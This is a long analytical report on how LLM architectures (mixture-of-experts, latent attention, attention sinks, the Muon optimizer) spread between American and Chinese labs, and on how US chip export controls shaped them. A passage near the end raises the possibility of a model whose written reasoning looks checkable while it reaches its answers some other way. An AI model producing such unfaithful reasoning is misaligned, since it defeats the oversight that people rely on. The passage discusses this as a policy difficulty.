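Meta released Llama 4 four months after DeepSeek-V3. All earlier Llama models had been dense, but Llama 4 used mixture-of-experts. Raschka considers Maverick, the larger of the two released Llama 4 models, very similar to V3 overall. But Maverick's specific design choices are older than DeepSeek's work. It puts experts in every second layer, as GShard did, and sends each token to one of them, as Switch Transformers did. Its shared expert dates back to a 2022 Microsoft paper by Rajbhandari and others. V3's success may have persuaded Meta to adopt mixture-of-experts, but Meta could have taken every part of this design from American research.

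OpenAI's gpt-oss models have no shared expert. The smaller one, with 21 billion parameters, uses four of 32 experts, which surprised Raschka because other developers were moving towards more and smaller experts. OpenAI also reduced the cache without MLA. In half of the layers of gpt-oss-120b, attention covers only the last 128 tokens, so just 18 layers need a cache that grows with the text. For each token, each of these layers stores eight keys and eight values of 64 two-byte numbers. Together, the 18 layers need about 37 kilobytes per token, compared with 70 for V3 and about 6 for Nemotron 3 Nano, which has only six attention layers. Because gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano are both much smaller than V3, the comparison does not show which method is better, but it does show that developers can get a small cache without DeepSeek's method.

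### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their best models. Google has said that several Gemini models use mixture-of-experts, but not how many experts they have or how large the experts are. The gpt-oss models are a poor guide to OpenAI's other models because, as Raschka suggests, OpenAI probably designed them specifically for open release.

xAI has provided a rare look at a closed model. In August 2025 it released the parameters of Grok 2.5, which had been its main commercial model the year before. The model has 270 billion parameters and eight large experts per layer, like Mixtral, plus a module that processes every token in the same way as a shared expert. So at least one large American company was still using the older kind of expert in 2024. Its later models may be different.

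OpenAI or Google may have used small experts before Dai and colleagues published their design, adopted them afterwards, or never used them. Their models' prices and speeds are not enough to tell which, because a company can lower its costs with many different designs, better software or newer chips.

### Open weights, papers and serving software

DeepSeek's open weights let other developers copy its models' dimensions exactly and test the finished models before spending money on their own. Its papers add details that the configuration files leave out, such as comparisons with rival designs, training settings and methods that failed. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers refer to Chinese models at similar rates in scientific papers, though American patents hardly mention them.

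Serving software is less visible but probably just as important. Most companies that run open-weight models use a program such as vLLM, which manages the KV caches of many users at once. According to Jin and colleagues, vLLM's method of allocating memory lets a server produce two to four times as many tokens with similar delays. vLLM can run a new kind of attention only after someone writes kernels for it. DeepSeek's popularity gave programmers a reason to write them for MLA, and the next developer to use MLA could start from their work.

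Mistral benefited from this. In vLLM, the code for Mistral Large 3 is a short extension of the code for V3. Mistral recommended vLLM to its users and said it had not had time to add the model to Transformers, another widely used library. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* says that Nvidia's engineers also prepared two other serving programs, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, and supplied attention and expert kernels for Blackwell chips. Mistral's later models received similar support. For example, vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* provides a ready-made command for running that model.

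Existing software makes it easier to copy a design closely than to invent a variation, which may be why Mistral kept so many of V3's dimensions. It also makes unusual designs less attractive, as MiniMax found with linear attention.

### What DeepSeek took from others

DeepSeek has also borrowed designs from US companies. V4 uses multi-query attention, which Shazeer proposed at Google. Its first few layers use hash routing, a method from researchers at Meta that assigns each token to experts by a fixed rule based on the token itself, so the model does not have to learn which experts to choose.

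V4 also uses an attention sink, for which DeepSeek cites OpenAI's work from 2025 and a 2024 paper by Xiao and others. In ordinary attention, the weights of the earlier tokens must add up to one, even if none of those tokens is relevant. An attention sink adds a learned number *s* for each head:

weight of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) ÷ (the sum of exp(*z*) over all the tokens + exp(*s*))

Here *zᵢ* is the token's score. If there are two earlier tokens and both score 0, ordinary attention gives each a weight of 0.5. When *s* is 2, each gets only about 0.11, so they contribute little to the head's output. OpenAI used this form of the method in gpt-oss, where DeepSeek's engineers could study it, as Mistral could study V3.

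DeepSeek trained most of V4 with Muon, an optimizer that the American researcher Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024. An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. The changes to a table of parameters can be broken down into independent directions, each with its own strength *s*. Muon brings all the strengths close to one, so that a few strong directions do not dominate. It does this by repeating a simple calculation:

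new *s* = 3.4445*s* − 4.775*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

A direction's strength rises from 0.1 to 0.34 after one step and to 0.99 after two. DeepSeek's program takes eight of these steps, then two with different numbers that bring the strengths to one. Muon reached DeepSeek partly through Moonshot, a Chinese competitor. According to Raschka, Moonshot was the first to use Muon for a production model of this size, Kimi K2, after tests on models of up to 16 billion parameters.

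For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek adapted YOCO, a 2024 design from researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It also based the cache's number format on Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, but left out one of NVFP4's two levels of scaling factors. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that the model converts the cached numbers back before using them, so a chip does not need to support the format. DeepSeek can therefore use it on Huawei's chips.

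Some methods have moved back and forth between China and other countries. In 2024, Meta's researchers published a form of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one. DeepSeek used the idea in V3, and later Nvidia included it in Nemotron 3 Super and Motif included it in Motif 3. By then DeepSeek was changing its approach, leaving the method out of V4.1-Flash's main training and instead training a separate module to draft several tokens at once for the main model to check.

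### Designs that developers changed or dropped

Developers have disagreed about whether to use shared experts. Alibaba used them in earlier models but left them out of Qwen3. Junyang Lin, one of the model's developers, told Raschka that he had no straight answer as to why, but that shared experts had not improved the model enough and the team worried about slower inference. Five months after Qwen3, Alibaba used a shared expert again in Qwen3-Next.

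DeepSeek itself has replaced MLA. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, merges neighbouring tokens instead, which no other model in the table with a known attention type does. Motif published its version of MLA four months after V4 came out. Developers who copy a published architecture can easily end up a generation behind, because training and testing a large model takes months.

Other researchers have also simplified DeepSeek's connections between layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single list of numbers for each token. ByteDance researchers proposed hyper-connections, which keep several lists and let the model learn how to read from, write to and mix them. DeepSeek constrained the mixing to keep the numbers from growing too large over many layers.

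*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested these parts separately in models with 15 billion parameters. An ordinary model had a loss of 1.678, and DeepSeek's version lowered it to 1.659. Without any mixing, the loss was 1.660, so the constrained mixing contributed almost nothing. DeepSeek's version also increased training time by 7 to 27 per cent in these tests. Tencent has left the mixing out of a preview of its Hy4 model.

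### Who gains most from published methods

Publishing efficient designs may mostly help the laboratories with the most chips. If a method doubles what each chip can do, a laboratory with 2,000 chips gains the equivalent of another 2,000, while one with 100,000 gains the equivalent of another 100,000. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown made a version of this argument in 2023. They distinguished an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets the largest developers reach new levels first.

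In the example, however, the larger laboratory has 50 times as much effective computing power both before and after. A model's loss tends to fall by a similar proportion each time its training computation doubles, so the loss of both laboratories' models would fall by about the same percentage. The larger laboratory gains more effective computing power in absolute terms, but its lead does not necessarily grow. If it was already secretly using an equivalent method, it gains nothing, and publication helps only its competitors.

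A company with better chips, such as H200s, can get more out of the same architecture than DeepSeek could with the H800s it used for V3. In 8-bit form, Mistral Large 3 fits on one server with eight H200s, which together hold 1,128 gigabytes. V3 is almost the same size but does not fit on a server with eight H800s.

Mistral trained Large 3 on nearly 50 per cent more chips than DeepSeek used for V3, each with the same processing power and faster links, but its results don't show it pulling ahead. Large 3 came out a year after V3 and was about as good as V3.1, in Raschka's reading of the test scores. Mistral has not said how long the training took, so the total computing power it used is unknown. According to news.at, which cites the model card, Mistral says Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but Chinese open-weight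 models still score higher.

The argument is mainly about companies such as OpenAI and Google, which have far more chips than Mistral. When DeepSeek released V4, it estimated from reasoning tests that the model was about three to six months behind the best closed models. By then, DeepSeek had been publishing its methods for more than two years. The largest laboratories may have kept their lead by combining their larger supply of chips with DeepSeek's methods or with their own.

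## What chip controls can and cannot steer

Washington could decide which resources Chinese laboratories would be short of, but it had little say in how they dealt with the shortage. This supports one part of a common lesson from DeepSeek's success, that a state cannot choose the direction in which AI design changes. The other part, that a state can change how AI systems are built, is doubtful because the evidence that the controls caused DeepSeek's designs is weak.

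### Where a government could have chosen differently

In the usual account, a rule makes one input scarce, laboratories find ways to use less of it, and their methods spread when they publish them. Washington had the most freedom in choosing which input to restrict. In 2022, BIS could have limited only processing power, as it did a year later. Nvidia would then have had to sell something like the H20 instead of the H800, and RAND argues that DeepSeek would have found it much harder to train V3 on such chips.

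A different limit would also have favoured different designs, since the H20 suits fine-grained experts well and multi-head latent attention (MLA) poorly. A government can therefore, in principle, favour some architectures by choosing what to restrict. But officials would have to predict several years ahead how engineers will respond, and in 2022 they did not even foresee the A800.

Chinese laboratories chose how to respond to the chip controls. A company short of chips can change its architecture, write better software, switch to Chinese chips, rent computing power abroad, buy smuggled chips or settle for a smaller model. Washington can make some of these options harder, as it did with renting in November 2026, but that does not determine which architecture a company will pick. MiniMax and DeepSeek used different kinds of attention under the same rules. Even Beijing, which has far more power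 over these companies, did not get the result it wanted when it encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's chips.

DeepSeek decided whether to publish its work, and only Beijing could have stopped it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 banned exporting the parameters of closed models to US adversaries, as Caputo notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Such a ban restricts what American companies send abroad, so it has no effect on what a Chinese company puts online. Washington could have discouraged American developers from using Chinese models, but it would have struggled to stop them from reading a paper and implementing its method themselves.

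### How much computing power an invention needs

Export controls could still affect architecture by making it harder to invent anything new, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, estimated how much computing power such tests take.

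He listed 36 methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those carried over from earlier models. For each, he added up the operations in all the original paper's experiments and, where he could, worked out the combined speed of the chips. He then counted how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under various limits.

| Method | Year | Operations in the experiments | Combined chip speed (trillion operations per second) |
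|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's parameters and the optimizer's records among chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2,200 |
| DeepSeek's fine-grained experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | unknown |
| DeepSeek's bias method for balancing experts | 2024 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | unknown |
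| Meta's multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | unknown |

Barnett found that even very strict limits would have ruled out only about half of the methods, whether they capped total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or hardware at the equivalent of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations to test. They produce the same results as older methods but faster, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of better methods in rival countries, which probably have enough chips already.

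DeepSeek developed five of the 36 methods, and these were among the more compute-intensive. The experiments for four of them took between 0.9 and 1.7 × 10²³ operations each. Training GPT-2 took on the order of 10²¹, so a compute limit at that level would have ruled out the experiments DeepSeek ran for all four.

However, Dai and colleagues could have developed fine-grained experts with much less computation. Nearly all of the 1.2 × 10²³ operations they used went into two long training runs to compare their 16-billion-parameter model with a dense one. Their smaller experiments had already shown the design's advantage, and each took only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

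The real export controls were also far looser than Barnett's limits. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would have taken about a year and a half to complete the experiments for MLA. The 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek's owner bought before the first rule could have completed them in a day and a half.

The hardware result is less informative about DeepSeek, because Barnett could not find the chip speed for 13 of the 36 methods, including all five of DeepSeek's. Of the 23 with known speeds, ten used more computing power than eight H100s could provide, and nearly all ten were techniques for training on many chips at once. A strict worldwide limit on hardware would therefore have steered research away from methods that only matter on large clusters, by making them difficult to develop.

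Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, and he had no data on the closed models of companies like OpenAI. He also did not model how researchers would adapt to a limit, though he thinks it plausible that they would turn to methods that need less computing power. Among methods that needed more than negligible computation, the number of operations used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold each year. If the trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop. DeepSeek could supply that many chips for one idea, but a laboratory has to test many ideas to find a good one.

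Inventing a method also takes much less computation than training a large model with it. Training V3 took about 20 times as many operations as the experiments for MLA. Export controls can therefore limit the size of the models a country trains even if they do little to stop its researchers from finding better designs.

### Methods that work only at large scale

Some methods help models of any size, while others help only large ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind compute-independent and the second compute-dependent. If the most valuable methods are compute-dependent, a country with few chips will benefit less from them, even when they are published.

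The researchers, who work at the University of Chicago, measure a method by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = computation the old method needs ÷ computation the new method needs for the same result

A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much computation, and a gain below 1 means it needs more. The paper first estimated gains from published results. It then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each, and counted how many steps each variant needed to reach the loss of a baseline model. If a variant never reached that loss, the paper compared the steps both models needed to reach the variant's best loss.

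| Method | Type | Gain from published results | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embedding | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
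| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | independent | not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a model to keep training stable. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention in blocks that fit in a chip's fastest memory. It shortened the larger model's training from 484 to 320 minutes without reducing the number of steps.

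Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on chips can slow progress but not stop it. Researchers with little computing power can still find and use compute-independent methods. But the largest gains in the table come from compute-dependent methods, which take many chips to test and exploit. Sanderson and colleagues add that well-equipped laboratories may find more methods of both kinds, because they can run more experiments.

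The experiments only modestly support this conclusion. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank in the larger model, with the combined gain falling from 3.48 to 1.80. The compute-dependent methods improved but never reached a gain of 1. Two of the reported gains also conflict with the paper's own data. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, below the baseline's 3.542, so by the paper's definition its gain should be at least 1, not 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem. If the losses are correct, both methods did better than the table suggests, which would strengthen the argument that they improve with scale. But V3 has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the larger test model, so even corrected figures would be weak evidence about models of that size.

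The researchers did not test mixture-of-experts. They classify it as compute-dependent because they think its main benefits appear in models trained with more than 10²³ operations. But Dai and colleagues' small mixture-of-experts models, trained with less than a four-hundredth of that, already did much better than a dense model with a similar amount of arithmetic. The upper estimate of 11 comes from comparing the GPU hours of V3 and Llama 3.1, which also differ in many other ways. The researchers acknowledge this and consider 7 more reliable.

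DeepSeek could develop its mixture-of-experts and sparse attention designs because it still had thousands of good chips. Commentators credit chip limits with producing these designs, but if the designs are more useful at larger scale, limits strict enough to keep a laboratory small would make them less useful to it.

### The case for tighter controls

Supporters of tighter controls argue that efficient designs make chips more valuable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that companies put the money they save through efficiency into training better models. If a new method halves the cost of training a model, a company with $100 million still spends all of it and gets a model that would previously have cost $200 million. He expected American laboratories to use DeepSeek's methods in this way, unless they had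 already found similar ones.

Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that export controls could not keep tens of thousands of chips out of China but could keep out millions. The United States and its allies might then be the only ones with such systems, and they might be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, since the company reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, perhaps a third to a half as many as the major American laboratories. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, so he has a commercial as well as a political interest in the question.

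RAND called for the government to update its rules faster. Reports of a ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China emerged in July 2024, but the rule came only in December, which gave Chinese companies months to stockpile the memory. RAND also called for more technical staff at BIS and restrictions on the H20.

The Foundation for American Innovation made similar proposals and wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. It accepts that the controls forced DeepSeek's engineers to look for ways to get more out of their hardware. But it argues that abundant chips also steer research by freeing American researchers to work on different problems, and cites OpenAI's first reasoning model as an example. This usefully corrects the idea that only scarcity leads to new designs.

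### The case for looser controls

Villasenor, writing for Brookings, argues that the United States should try to stay ahead of China through investment at home and regulation that encourages innovation. He says that broad controls cost American companies sales and do little for the country's lead. He also expects China to make its own leading chips eventually, which would give it plenty of computing power in addition to the efficient methods it developed while computing power was scarce.

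Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is more concerned about who supplies the chips. In remarks prepared for Congress in December 2026, he argued that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its products and set technical standards before expanding abroad. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports that he compared this to the contest over 5G mobile networks. He accepted that national security must set the limits on exports, and said American buyers should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than buyers in any other country. Nvidia would profit from sales to China. Huang has valued the country's AI market at 50 billion dollars, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

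Some supporters of controls agree with Huang that China will build its own chip industry but draw the opposite conclusion. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told The Cipher Brief that China is determined to make its own AI chips whatever the United States does. He considers controls on chip-making machines the most important measure because limited access to those machines is the main constraint on Chinese production. Selling Nvidia chips to China would not remove Beijing's reasons for wanting its own.

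### What happened in 2026

Allowing H200 sales could have tested Huang's argument, but few of the chips seem to have reached China. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Together, the approved chips would have had about 430 times the processing power of the cluster that trained V3.

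US approval did not guarantee sales. Nvidia described its shipments as limited. In August, it told the US financial regulator that the Chinese government was restricting some of these sales, and in November it said it had stopped sending H200s to China. Beijing was therefore helping to protect Huawei's home market even while Washington was willing to let Nvidia compete there. This weakens Huang's argument that access to American chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on them, because Beijing can refuse the chips.

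Other evidence supports part of his case. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a Chinese industry analyst says that companies planning to run their models on H200s will have to change their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to Chinese chips. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which wants this to happen, but the long waits for Huawei's 950DT also suggest a move to Chinese chips.

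The same waits show that a lack of chips is also holding Chinese companies back. Global Times cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to stop Chinese companies from training models on the output of American ones could widen the gap between the two countries' best models through 2027. This is a forecast, but it contradicts the idea that scarcity helps China overall.

On balance, the events of 2026 support Amodei and RAND's claim that Chinese developers would do better with more chips. They do not show whether selling older chips would slow Huawei down, because neither government allowed such sales for long. Both sides could be right about the effects they emphasise, since controls can hold back Chinese laboratories now and still help Huawei in the longer term.

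Enforcement also remains a problem. After Huang testified in private on 1 December, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Meeks added that Huang had not specifically said these were Nvidia's. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that members of Congress were by then pressing for at least four bills on chip exports. One would require companies to track where advanced chips are, and another would give Congress more power over sales. A third would press allied countries to stop servicing chip-making machines in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. These bills would affect how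 many chips Chinese developers get and when, but none concerns how they design their models.

### Steering towards safer designs

Sanderson and colleagues argue that governments should look beyond hardware and consider ways to guide research on algorithms. A government could, for example, try to favour designs that make it easier to understand what a model is doing or to notice when it is about to cause harm.

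Policymakers who wanted chip controls to steer developers toward models that are easier to interpret or monitor would first have to know which designs those are. Researchers have not established whether mixture-of-experts or sparse attention makes a model harder to interpret or monitor than a comparable model without it. Mistral's "Mixtral of Experts" found that Mixtral's experts hardly specialise by subject, so knowing which experts a token used reveals little about what the model is working on. But a dense model does not provide that information at all, so the finding does not show that using experts makes a model harder to interpret.

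Chip controls are also easier to enforce than a rule about safe designs would be. BIS can calculate a chip's score from its specifications, and an exporter can check it before shipping. Only a few companies design the best AI chips, and even fewer factories can make them. There is no agreed unit for measuring how understandable a model is, and thousands of developers can change an architecture by editing code. A regulator can read the number of layers and experts from an open-weight model's configuration file, but only after the developer has released it. For a closed model, the regulator would need the company's cooperation or a legal right to inspect it.

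Governments have therefore tended to regulate AI through the computing power used to train it. Caputo explains that this worked well while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, because regulators could track the chips and focus on a few big companies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Caputo warns that such thresholds become less useful when developers improve models in other ways, such as having them reason longer before answering.

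Efficient architectures create the same difficulty. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times as many operations as the European threshold, while DeepSeek's V3, which is at least as good on many tests, took a third of the threshold. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities, so the law does not depend entirely on the threshold. But a developer that adopts DeepSeek's methods can train a more capable model before the presumption of systemic risk applies.

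A rule that targets a proxy for safety could also fail the way the 2022 limit on link speed did. Nvidia met that limit with chips that were nearly as useful for training. If a government required models to write out their reasoning in plain language so that people could check it, a developer could comply with a model that produces readable text but reaches its answers some other way. The regulator would need to test whether the text reflects the model's actual computation, which is much harder than looking up a chip's speed.

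Making a safer design easier to adopt may work better than restricting the alternatives. Published models and ready-made software helped MLA spread outside China. A government could give a promising design similar help by funding large tests of it, releasing the resulting models and supporting the software other developers would need.

A government could also cover part of the extra cost of a safer design. If the design needed 20 per cent more computation, a final training run like V3's would cost about 1.1 million dollars more at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, which a government could easily afford for a few models. But the extra cost of running the models would last as long as people used them, and a company in a price war would have a strong reason to switch back to the cheaper design once the subsidy ended.
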